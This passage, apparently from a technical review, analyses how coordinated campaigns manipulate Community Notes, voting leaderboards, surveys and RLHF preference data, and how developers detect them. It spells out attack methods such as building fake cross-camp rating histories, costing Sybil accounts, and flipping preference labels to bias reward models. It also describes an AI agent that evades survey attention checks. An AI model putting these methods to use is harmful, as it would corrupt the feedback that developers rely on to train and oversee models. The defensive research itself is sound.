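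The algorithm has a filter that discards raters whose votes match its verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. Truong and colleagues tested it against raters who, without coordinating, voted down every good note they saw. The filter removed most of these raters until they made up about 12% of the total. Above that share, their votes changed so many verdicts that they appeared to agree with the consensus, and the algorithm stopped publishing any good notes.

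The algorithm also makes many mistakes without any attack. With only honest raters and no polarization, it failed to publish 30% to 40% of the good notes. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%, so sparse ratings probably explain much of the problem.

These tests used only the core score and the filter to judge notes, leaving out X's other safeguards. According to Selvam and colleagues, X also looks for raters who vote together, and it can keep showing a published note until its score falls to 0.39 rather than 0.40. But many of X's safeguards can only stop a note from being shown, so they don't help a good note that a campaign has voted down.

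The simulation may also understate what a campaign can do, because it scattered hostile raters across the notes at random, whereas X's contributors choose what to rate. A coordinated group could cast a dozen hostile votes on each of a few notes while making up a tiny share of all contributors.

### Faking agreement between camps

A campaign that wants to publish a bad note has to make its accounts look like opponents. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI, describe a two-phase way to do this. The accounts first rate existing notes as people with different viewpoints would. Once the algorithm has placed them in opposing camps, they all rate the target note "helpful".

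X releases its ratings after 48 hours, so accounts that want to rate new notes convincingly have to guess each note's quality and viewpoint. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict both from the note's text. They then simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes, always choosing the rating closest to what someone with the account's assigned viewpoint would give. The accounts' resulting viewpoints ranged from −0.4 to 0.4.

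The researchers then calculated how many well-placed votes would lift recent notes over the 0.40 threshold. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median quality scores needed fewer than ten votes, assuming the accounts can take any viewpoint from −1 to 1. The figure was 7.0% within the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached. Fewer than ten votes could not lift any note scoring below −0.05, the level at which X labels notes unhelpful. The attack therefore works best on mediocre notes, which can still be misleading.

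Selvam and colleagues put the cost of lifting one note at $30.50, which covers ten phone numbers for a month at $3 each and ten votes at five cents each. This excludes the cost of building voting histories, which would add $50 for 100 earlier ratings from each of ten accounts at the same price per vote. Accounts must also be at least six months old, so an attacker must plan ahead or buy existing ones. The total is still small, and the attacker can reuse the accounts.

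In rare cases, the best vote for raising a note's score is "not helpful". Suppose 20 raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 have all called a note helpful. Its quality score is about 0.24, because the algorithm attributes much of their support to their shared viewpoint. If a rater with a more extreme viewpoint of −1 then votes "not helpful", the score rises to 0.28. Support no longer appears to grow as viewpoints become more negative, so the algorithm attributes more of the earlier support to quality. A "helpful" vote from the same rater would have raised the score only to 0.25.

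On the graph, the extra point pulls down the far left end of the line, tilting the line and raising its height at viewpoint zero. Selvam and colleagues show that this can happen when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side. They consider this undesirable because a vote against a note shouldn't help it.

X has several defences against faked agreement. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, which makes it harder to use the same accounts on many notes. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but accounts built for this attack already meet this requirement. After the research, X began checking each score against ratings it had solicited from contributors, and it withholds a note if the two differ too much. Publication also offers some protection, because a visible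 note attracts more raters, who may vote a bad one back down.

### Two proposed repairs

Goyal and colleagues would give more weight to raters whose past votes track quality. They multiply the note's quality by a number for each rater, ρ:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u i_n + f_u f_n$$

The algorithm estimates ρ from all of a rater's votes, after removing the effects of leniency and viewpoint. The more strongly the remainder correlates with the quality scores, the higher ρ is and the more influence the rater has. Weighting raters by how well the model predicts their votes would be simpler, but it would reward the most partisan raters, since their votes are the easiest to predict.

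The researchers tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. When they replaced some raters' votes with votes that were purely partisan, random or always "helpful", those raters' average weight fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, compared with at least 1 for honest raters. The method also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to get equally close to its own later estimates, so good notes might appear sooner.

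Protection against coordinated voting was weaker. In this test, 100 groups of raters with established histories each voted down high-quality notes from the opposing side. With ten raters per group, the mean squared change in the targeted notes' scores was 8% smaller than under the existing algorithm, and with 40 it was 39% smaller. Because the measure squares each change, a 39% reduction means scores typically moved about 22% less. The test did not measure how many notes would have dropped below the publication threshold.

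Goyal and colleagues don't claim their method is strategyproof, and warn that any reputation score gives people a reason to manipulate it. The accounts in Selvam and colleagues' attack would probably keep roughly normal weights, because they build their histories by voting as the model predicts someone who responds to quality would vote.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) proposes comparing each note with notes that X has already published. The rule uses four measures for each of the two camps: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings and the number of ratings from people with strong viewpoints. To qualify, a note must match or beat at least five earlier published notes on all eight measures and have a minimum amount of support. No note that X rejected may match or beat it on all eight measures, and it must still qualify after one more opposing vote of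 the maximum weight.

Under this rule, an extra supporting vote can't make a note lose its place, as long as the raters' estimated viewpoints stay fixed. X's score lacks this property because a lukewarm supporting vote can lower a note's average, and a vote from a rater who shares the note's viewpoint can make its support look more partisan.

Laprevotte suggests publishing a note if either X's algorithm or the precedent rule approves it. Among 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, this would have published 35,945 notes in addition to the 91,670 that X published. Randomly sampled raters judged the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X's algorithm chose. The table shows how often established accounts in a simulation could change the outcome for 10,000 published notes (suppression) and 10,000 unpublished ones (promotion).

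| Accounts | Suppressed, X's core score | Suppressed, either rule | Promoted, X's core score | Promoted, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Up to 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% | 4.0% | 17.7% |
| Up to 10 | 82.9% | 78.7% | 18.3% | 48.0% |
| Up to 20 | 92.6% | 91.8% | 66.5% | 69.3% |

Under X's core score, suppressing a note is far easier than promoting one, partly because published notes tend to score close to the publication threshold. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the algorithm, the median score of notes that X published was 0.416, so a single hostile vote can be enough to push many of them below the threshold.

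Adding the precedent rule reduces suppression because an attacker has to block a note under both rules. But it also makes promotion easier because the attacker can pick whichever rule is easier to satisfy. Requiring both rules to approve a note would have the opposite effects. Raising X's threshold involves the same trade-off, making bad notes harder to publish and good ones easier to block.

Laprevotte also tested a stricter version, in which a note must still qualify after losing one supporting vote of maximum weight. Promotion by up to five accounts fell from 17.7% to 11.9%, but suppression by one account rose from 5.6% to 8.3%. The stricter version cut the number of added notes to 19,927.

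The precedent rule helps most against one or two accounts. With 20 accounts, an attacker can suppress over 90% of the published notes and promote about two-thirds of the unpublished ones under either system. These percentages come from a reconstruction that published only about 60% of the notes X's core algorithm had published and that omits X's checks for coordinated voting. They are more useful for comparing the rules than for predicting the results of an attack on X.

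Which error matters more depends on what the votes control. Suppressing a note leaves a misleading post uncorrected, while promoting a bad one shows a false or slanted correction to everyone who sees the post. X can tolerate much suppression because most posts have no note anyway, but that does little for the people a campaign targets.

### Meta's version and divisions the algorithm misses

Meta announced in January 2025 that its own Community Notes, built from X's open-source algorithm, would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States. It later asked the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, which countries to exclude when expanding the programme. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, recommends initially excluding countries with a history of large-scale disinformation networks.

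Meta told the Board that it had found no coordinated attempts to game the programme. But the Board cited Truong and colleagues' finding that 5% to 20% of raters can suppress targeted notes, and concluded that it could not tell whether Meta's safeguards were adequate. It also noted that a published note stays open to further votes for two weeks, which gives a campaign time to remove it. The Board had only limited, confidential data and did not evaluate how well the programme works in the United States, so its opinion identifies risks but does not establish how common attacks are.

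A more basic concern is that the algorithm uses only one line of division, whichever best explains past ratings. That might be party politics, but it could also be attitudes to a football star. In a country divided by religion, language and caste as well as party, two large groups that disagree about politics may share a prejudice against a minority. If both rate a note hostile to that minority as helpful, the algorithm treats their shared prejudice as agreement between opponents. The minority can do little to stop this, especially if few of its members are contributors.

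Experts told the Board that an algorithm could handle several divisions at once. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra dimensions might pick up differences in tone or humour instead of social divisions. Goyal and colleagues add that most raters have rated too few notes to estimate these dimensions reliably.

Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, says the company will partly implement the Board's recommendation. Meta promises to report on any criteria it considers for the expansion but does not commit to leaving out particular countries.

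### What bridging would mean for preference training

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using bridging to train language models that write notes. They call this untested method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a new note, and the Community Notes formula would turn those predictions into a quality score. Training would reward the language model for high scores.

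For a general chatbot, a developer would first have to work out which raters disagree with each other. Community Notes can do this because many people rate the same note; by January 2025, notes averaged almost 70 ratings each. A chatbot's answer usually gets one vote at most. The reward model would have to infer viewpoints from votes on different answers to different prompts, and a campaign could manipulate those inferences too. Like the Pessimistic Median, bridging would need many votes from each rater, which feedback buttons seldom provide.

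Bridging resists campaigns that draw on one side of a division the algorithm has learned, but offers little protection against others. The main division among a chatbot's raters may not be political. If raters differ mostly over whether they like long or short answers, bridging would reward answers that both groups accept, and votes from a political bloc with members in both groups would look like broad agreement. A campaign for a brand would be even easier to run, because people paid to praise a soft drink can come from every political camp and don't need to fake their voting histories.

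Applying this rule to training would also carry over the veto from Community Notes. If few raters from one camp judge answers about vaccines, a small group that joins that camp could push down any answer on the subject. A veto in Community Notes stops a note from appearing, but lowering an answer's score in training also makes its rivals more likely, so the group could use its veto to promote another answer.

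Suppose two equal camps each have a favourite answer, which they rate 1 and their opponents rate 0, and both camps rate a compromise 0.6. Ignoring the penalties, an answer's quality score is the average of the two camps' ratings, so each favourite gets 0.5 and the compromise wins with 0.6. If slightly more than a third of one camp (about a sixth of all raters) buries the compromise by falsely rating it 0, its score falls below 0.5 and both favourites overtake it. X's limit on a note's viewpoint would rule out both favourites for being too one-sided, so a developer who used the quality score alone as a reward would lose that protection.

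Many political questions seem to have answers that both sides accept. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States to judge AI answers on 20 contested issues. On every issue, at least one answer had an average approval above 0.60 from both sides, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree". For school vouchers and for whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 on both sides. These scores indicate mild approval, and the study found that people on each side approved less of balanced answers than of one-sided ones.

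Training a model towards such answers has a drawback when the camps want incompatible things. On a question of policy, most people may accept a chatbot answer that sets out both positions. On a question of fact, one camp may reject the correct answer, and bridging would then favour a vaguer one. Community Notes already has this problem to some extent. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of the misleading posts on X that had an accurate note written for them never showed it to users. X can leave a disputed note unpublished, but a chatbot has to respond, and a model trained this way would tend to give an answer that neither camp minds very much, whether or not it is true.

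## Controlling who rates and what they rate

Medians, influence caps, Byzantine ranking and bridging protect a model only while a campaign controls a limited number of raters. In practice these methods count accounts, and one person can open many. If 10,000 honest raters have one account each, a campaign needs 1,112 Sybil accounts to make up 10% of the total and 10,000 to make up half, the point at which even the median fails.

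### What an extra account costs

In 2002 John Douceur showed that a system cannot prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts his result and Cheng and Friedman's later proof that no symmetric reputation score is safe from Sybil accounts. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of who trusts whom, so an attacker can copy the whole pattern with fake accounts that earn the same scores as the originals. Some asymmetric scores are safe, and these can measure trust outward from accounts the operator has chosen, much as Tournesol favours people whom trusted contributors vouch for.

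A company that runs a chatbot or a leaderboard can act as the central authority, but it seldom knows who its users are. It usually asks for something that costs money to duplicate, such as a phone number. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) gives average prices of $0.26 for a phone verification in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. At the American price, the 1,112 accounts would cost about $289, and 10,000 would cost $2,600.

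The real cost may be lower, because one phone number can often verify several accounts. Using prices from 2013 and 2014, Maleki and colleagues calculated that 60 Google accounts would cost $8.74 with a separate verification for each, but only $2.02 to $5.38 if every SIM card supported five accounts. A defender who assumed one number per account would have overestimated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. To remove the saving, a defender could allow up to three accounts per phone number when SIM cards were expensive, but only one when they were cheap.

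Stricter checks cost an attacker more. X requires Community Notes contributors to have a phone number from a trusted carrier. Selvam and colleagues price such a number at about $3 a month, so 1,112 accounts would cost over $3,300 for the first month. A more radical proposal is the pseudonym party, where people meet in person and each collect one credential. This would stop one person from holding many accounts, but an attacker could still pay attendees for their votes.

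### What each barrier adds to the bill

Huang, Nasr and colleagues give a formula for an attacker's costs in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here *N* is the number of actions the attack needs and *m* is the number each account can take before the site blocks it. The last term is the one-time cost of building a detector that recognizes the target model's answers. Without defences, one account is enough and each action is almost free, so the attacker pays only for the detector, about $440.

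In the simulation, moving the second-placed model to first place took 45,000 battles. The table estimates how much each defence would add to the cost of that attack.

| Defence | Assumed price | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Login, with 100 battles per account | $0.26 per account | $117 |
| The same, with stricter phone checks | $3 per account | $1,350 |
| A CAPTCHA for every battle | $0.70 per thousand | $32 |
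| A new prompt for every battle | $2.20 per prompt | $99,000 |

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The price in the table is what human solvers charged about a decade ago. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* reports that advanced bots can now solve the puzzles. CAPTCHAs therefore stop crude bots but add little to the cost of a determined campaign.

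Daily limits mostly slow an attacker down. If each account may take part in ten battles a day, 450 accounts need ten days to complete 45,000 battles. That delay could matter for a newly released model, whose ranking attracts the most attention in its first days.

Requiring new prompts looks far more effective because the attacker has to train a detector for each prompt, using answers from about 30 models. But a company promoting its own model can avoid this work by hiding a watermark in the model's answers or checking answers against a log of what the model has written. An attacker with a detector that works on any prompt would avoid it too. The rule would also discount votes from honest visitors who ask common questions.

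According to its *Leaderboard Policy*, LMArena ran an automated CAPTCHA check on every chat and vote in 2025 and was planning an optional login. The login would not raise an attacker's costs if votes cast without it counted equally. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that no barrier can stop a rich attacker, who could hire many real people to vote.

### Who chooses the items

When raters can choose what to rate, a campaign's share of the votes on a target can be much larger than its share of the raters. Suppose 10,000 people rate 4,000 answers, and 100 of them belong to a campaign. The honest raters vote on 20 answers each, which comes to about 50 votes per answer. If all 100 campaign members vote on the same answer, they supply two-thirds of its votes, although they are only 1% of the raters.

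Now suppose the developer assigns 50 randomly chosen raters to each answer. An average of 0.5 campaign members will judge the target answer, and the chance of getting three or more is about 1.4%. The campaign would need as many accounts as there are honest raters to expect half of the votes on it. In general, a group that makes up a share *p* of the raters casts about a share *p* of the votes on any randomly assigned item.

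A small campaign is more likely to get a majority by chance when fewer people judge each answer. If a campaign has 10% of the raters and three people judge each answer, its members will be in the majority on 2.8% of answers. This hardly helps a campaign with one target, but it might be enough for a saboteur who doesn't care which answers are affected.

Because raters can choose which Community Notes to rate, organizers have been able to direct votes at particular notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that X rated helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. The account it corrected then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to vote the note down. About a day later, the note lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the journalists found at least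 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

Self-selection skews ratings even without a coordinated campaign. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small minority of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings. They are selective about what they rate and substantially more polarized than contributors as a whole.

Developers can easily choose which items paid annotators rate. To do the same with users who click feedback buttons, they would have to show those users prompts and answers from other people's conversations, which raises privacy problems. Arena picks the two models at random, but its visitors write the prompts and can often recognize the models, so a campaign can still concentrate its votes.

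### Checking volunteers against a random sample

X uses random selection to check note scores, but contributors can still rate any note they like. X also asks some of them for ratings through notifications and a feed of notes that need help, then compares each note's score with the score that the requested ratings alone would give.

Selvam and colleagues calculate that if the sample includes 1% of eligible accounts, an attacker needs 100 times as many accounts to get the same number sampled, which would raise the cost of lifting one note from $30.50 to about $3,000. The cost also grows with the number of contributors, because a fixed number of attackers makes up a smaller share of a larger pool. But like many of X's safeguards, the check can only block notes.

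Inviting raters at random also doesn't guarantee that those who respond are a random sample. If 1% of the invited accounts belong to a campaign and all of them respond, but only one in ten honest contributors does, the campaign supplies about 9% of the ratings. A developer can reduce this problem by paying people to respond or by measuring how response rates differ between groups.

If a developer draws raters from existing accounts, a campaign can still enter the sample by creating enough accounts. A developer could instead recruit a panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so that extra accounts would not help. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, considers surveys recruited this way likely immune to fake respondents, and surveys that anyone can join the most exposed. Recruiting by post is slower and more expensive,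 so it is better suited to checking a model before release than to collecting a million votes.

### Fraud and AI respondents in paid work

People cheat on platforms that pay for answers, even though paid annotators seem easier to control than anonymous volunteers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in answering surveys for money. Researcher Leib Litman found that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English. He also found people on Facebook buying and selling worker accounts for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, so an account can pass an identity check and later belong to someone else.

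Some raters may also be AI agents rather than people. Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys while posing as a person with a given age, education and politics. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and bots. When he instructed it to favour one party, the agent still reported its assigned party identity but changed its other answers. When instructed to favour Republicans, it chose the Republican candidate 97% of the time, up from 38%. Balancing raters by their stated politics would not correct for such fake raters.

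Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents and the race was close, so this is another near-tie that a few false responses could decide. An attacker would also have to get the fake respondents into the poll's sample.

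Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (*Reply to Westwood*, 2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection seems right. It is less reassuring for a chatbot company whose users can open free accounts and leave a single rating.

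Measured rates of suspected AI responses vary widely between survey platforms. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) chose five tests failed by only 2.4% of people they had met in person. On seven platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. A Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify these results because Prolific hasn't shared its detection tool. MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, was the outlier in both studies.

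In tests by Zhang and colleagues, only one AI agent escaped detection every time. Its designer knew the tests in advance, and the agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The researchers conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to earn money, but a campaign doesn't need to make a profit. At a net $5.23 each, 1,000 fake responses would cost about $5,200, plus the price of the accounts.

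A more common problem is a real worker who asks a chatbot for help. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their work on Prolific. About 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but they used it for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The true rate of AI assistance could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services. The rate also depends on the task and the platform. In surveys of 250 people, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI-assisted responses from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk.

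Preference votes are especially hard to protect from AI use. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended text. Workers were paid in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision followed. But 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so a platform that could identify those few people would remove most of these submissions.

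An identity check can establish that a real person opened an account, but not who or what casts its votes. If many annotators consult the same chatbot, their votes may lean the same way even if the annotators never coordinate. The methods that count raters would treat these votes as independent human opinions. None of these studies examined the professional workforces that supply most preference data, so their rates are only a rough guide to those workforces.

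### Who pays for stricter control

Every barrier also burdens honest raters. Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use a leaderboard differently once they have to log in. Someone with a medical or political question, for example, might not ask it from an account linked to their phone number. The researchers also suggest capping each account's activity at a level such as the median for ordinary users, which would restrict up to half of them.

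Phone and identity checks exclude people who lack the right documents, carrier or account history. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that stricter checks would keep out legitimate contributors, and that CAPTCHAs could reduce participation and slow the correction of misleading posts. A limit on accounts per phone number mainly affects families who share one. Raising the price of verification codes can be worse. In one case Maleki and colleagues calculated, it cost an honest newcomer more but cost the attacker nothing, because the attacker was sharing SIM cards. If these barriers keep out mostly poorer users or people in certain countries, the remaining raters will be less representative even if they are all honest.

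Random assignment and panels also shift power from voters to whoever runs the draw. The *Feedback Gerrymandering* experiment showed that an organizer can steer a model just by choosing who judges which item. A random draw prevents this, provided the organizer doesn't repeat it until it produces a panel they want. Publishing the procedure in advance and using a source of randomness that outsiders can check would make such redrawing harder.

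Even when raters are drawn fairly, the result depends on who is eligible. Huang, Nasr and colleagues cite research in which MTurk workers rated computer-generated text very differently than schoolteachers did. A developer who draws a panel from only one of these groups influences the result before anyone votes.

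## Detecting coordinated raters

Account checks and random assignment can keep a campaign small, but some of its votes will still reach the data. A developer can look for them in one rater's record, the pattern of votes across many raters, the reward model's scores and the finished model's behaviour. Most of these searches require a record of who cast each vote. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that RLHF datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably include rater IDs, so a developer has to plan for detection before collecting votes.

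### One rater's votes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose two tests for leaderboard voters in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The first assumes that the operator can estimate from past votes how honest users behave. The operator takes the probability that an honest user would have cast each of a user's votes, and combines these into a measure of surprise:

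$$T = -2 \sum_i \ln P(\text{vote}_i \mid \text{honest})$$

The operator simulates many honest users and flags a real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated users score at least as high.

Suppose a user judges ten pairs of answers, and honest users choose the stronger model in each pair 73% of the time. An honest user will vote against the stronger model 2.7 times on average. The test flags anyone who does so seven or more times, which would wrongly flag 0.6% of honest users. It can't flag anyone who has cast only three votes, because 2% of honest users would vote against the stronger model all three times. Short records are common in the study's Arena data, which holds 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each.

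The test also misses votes that are too predictable. A user who always votes for the favourite gets the lowest possible score, so a campaign for a strong model is harder to spot than one for a weak model. An operator could add a second check for suspiciously low scores. In the example, this check would flag someone who had voted for the favourite 15 times in a row.

In experiments on Arena data, the first test could identify attackers who always voted for their target and chose at random between other models. It failed when attackers used the public ranking to decide their other votes. To catch these attackers, the operator publishes scores with small random errors, and the second test checks whether a user's votes fit the published scores better than the true ones. If the probabilities of each vote under the true and published scores are known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no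 other test catches more attackers at the same rate of false alarms.

The trap can take many votes to catch an attacker. If honest users prefer one model 60% of the time and the published scores imply 40%, each vote multiplies or divides the odds that the user is copying the ranking by 1.5. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 60 votes on such pairs. Larger errors in the published scores catch attackers sooner, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that these errors also move more models out of their true places, which misleads everyone else who reads the ranking.

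A developer can mix test pairs, whose better answer it already knows, into the work of paid annotators. Someone who clicks at random has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, while an annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. This is a good way to catch careless annotators, but it is little help in detecting a campaign unless the test pairs cover the campaign's topic. If that topic is contested, the developer would first have to decide which answers are right.

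### When the consensus is the standard

Dawid and Skene's method, published in 1979, estimates how reliable raters are without any known answers. It takes the majority verdict on each item as provisionally correct, measures how often each rater agrees with those verdicts, and recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to the raters who agreed most. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing. Goyal and colleagues point out that in this kind of model, a reliable rater is one who agrees with the consensus.

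A bloc can take over that consensus. Suppose ten raters judge the same long list of pairs. Six are honest and choose the better answer 70% of the time, while four belong to a campaign and always choose the worse one. Because the honest raters make mistakes, the worse answer gets a majority on 58% of the pairs and ties on another 30%. If coin flips settle the ties, the campaign's members appear 73% accurate and the honest raters only 52%.

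The standard formula then gives each campaign vote more than 13 times the weight of an honest one. The campaign wins every pair in the next round, and its members look perfectly reliable. They were in the majority on most items, even though they never made up half of the raters. The Community Notes filter that compares raters with the consensus has the same weakness, and in simulations by Truong and colleagues it stopped working when about 12% of raters were hostile.

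A developer can reduce this risk by fixing some verdicts in advance, using known answers or a trusted panel. A developer could also weight raters by how well their votes track quality, using a score that Goyal and colleagues proposed for Community Notes. On synthetic data, the score's AUC was above 0.94, meaning a randomly chosen good rater outscored a randomly chosen bad one more than 94% of the time. But the quality estimates come from the raters themselves, so a large enough bloc could distort this score too.

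### Raters who vote together

Comparing raters' votes can reveal a campaign even when each rater's votes look ordinary alone. Suppose 10,000 honest raters each vote on 20 answers chosen at random from 4,000. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of raters, on average only about one will have five or more answers in common. If 100 members of a campaign all vote on the same five answers, they create 4,950 such pairs.

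Honest raters with shared interests often make similar choices, so software has to distinguish them from coordinated campaigns. CopyCatch, which Beutel and colleagues built for Facebook in 2013, looks for users who liked the same pages at about the same times. It starts with a small group, then alternates between adjusting the pages and times and updating the set of users who match them. This requires a user ID, an item and a timestamp for each vote.

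FRAUDAR, by Hooi and colleagues (2016), looks for dense clusters of raters and items, without using timing. It scores each cluster by dividing the number of votes between its raters and items by the total number of raters and items in it. Starting with all raters and items, it repeatedly removes whichever one leaves the highest score, then returns the highest-scoring cluster it found. Votes on popular items count for less because unrelated raters often choose the same ones. In a graph of 1.47 billion Twitter follows, it found a cluster of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing they used services that sell followers.

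Honest votes on other items don't hide such a cluster, because they leave the votes inside it unchanged. But a group that shares only five targets cannot score above five, however many members it has. In the example, the honest raters and their answers score 14.3 before any discount for popular items, while the 100 campaign members and their five targets score 4.8. The campaign would need about 17 shared targets to score higher than the honest raters. Density is therefore better at detecting a business that sells votes to many customers than a campaign with a single cause. For a single-cause campaign, counting the items that pairs of raters share works better.

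Random assignment removes this evidence, because the developer decides which items raters share. The developer can still measure how often raters agree. On pairs where 73% of honest raters choose the same answer, two independent raters will agree 61% of the time, and the chance that they agree on 20 pairs in a row is about one in 22,000. Such a run would be strong evidence against two raters whom the developer already suspected. But in a search through 50 million pairs of raters with that much overlap, it would occur by chance more than 2,000 times.

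Community Notes uses group detection on a live system. Its pilot version showed the notes with the most helpful ratings, regardless of the raters' history, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). X now runs what Selvam and colleagues call Correlated Rater Detection, a set of methods that look for anomalous patterns in who rates the same notes. X may discard the suspicious ratings, or recalculate the scores without them and look for notes whose scores change a lot. Accounts are easier to find the more notes they target together. Selvam and colleagues do not give error rates for these checks, so it is hard to judge how many groups the checks miss or how many innocent raters they flag.

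X later extended the system to cover coordination between note writers and raters. In the announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, X said it prevents ratings with "anomalous correlations" from helping a note reach helpful status. Social Media Today interprets this as counting the whole group as one user, which is milder than discarding its ratings. Counting the group as one user would also weaken its attempts to vote down a good note, but X's wording covers only ratings that help a note.

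Evidence from outside the platform can also expose a group that votes notes down. Columbia Journalism Review found Telegram appeals that showed the target and the time of the request. An operator could compare the ratings before and after each appeal and check whether the same accounts responded every time. A sudden rise in votes is much weaker evidence without such a post, since a news story can cause one too.

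### Which votes changed the reward model

If a reward model starts to favour something strange, a developer can work backwards to the votes responsible. The most direct way is to remove some votes, retrain the model and see what changes. An influence function estimates the effect of each vote without retraining:

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The last term describes how vote *i* pulls on the model's parameters. *H* measures how strongly the full dataset constrains those parameters, and the first term measures how changing them would affect the model's error on a small set of trusted examples. A positive result means the vote increases the model's error on those examples.

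In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores can detect flipped labels, using 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour long answers, or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result. The influence scores detected the length flips with an AUC of 0.80 and the sycophancy flips with an AUC of 0.71, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods and 0.5 for guessing.

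The researchers then searched the original labels for a bias towards long answers. Human checkers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. The method is therefore useful for deciding which labels to review, but deleting everything it flags would remove many correct labels.

The method also depends on having trusted examples that test for the right problem. As few as 50 were enough, but when they came from a different dataset, the AUC for detecting length bias fell to 0.62. A developer therefore has to suspect a particular bias before looking for it. Preparing 100,000 votes took 11 hours of computing, but calculating the scores then took 92 seconds, so checking for a second bias should be quick.

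The evidence becomes much stronger if the developer knows who cast each vote. Suppose the scores of false and honest votes follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.80. Averaging the scores of ten independent votes per rater raises the AUC to over 0.99 if all of a campaign member's votes are false. If only one in ten is false, the AUC falls to about 0.60. Averaging only the votes on the suspected topic would recover much of the lost accuracy.

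Adding up single-vote estimates can give a very inaccurate estimate of a whole group's effect. Suppose honest raters prefer A to B by 73 votes to 27, and a campaign adds 100 votes for B. Removing the whole campaign moves the Bradley-Terry gap from −0.55 to 0.99, a change of 1.55. The influence estimates for the 100 votes add up to only 0.79. Each estimate is small because it is calculated with the other 99 false votes still in the data.

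*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) improves on the simple sum by adding a term for each pair of examples that captures whether the two affect the outcome in similar ways. In the researchers' tests on six combinations of datasets and small models, the new estimates followed the results of retraining much more closely. They did not test reward models in this part of the study, and their correction applies only when the measured outcome is a curved function of the model's parameters. It would not change the estimate of 0.79, because the score gap is a linear function of the scores.

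Retraining without the group avoids these errors. A leaderboard operator can do this for every suspicious group, because fitting a Bradley-Terry ranking takes little compute. X does something similar when it recalculates note scores without anomalous ratings. For a large reward model, a developer could use influence estimates to choose a few groups and retrain only for those. A large effect doesn't show that a group lied, because removing sincere raters with unusual views can change a model just as much.

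### Comparing the model before and after

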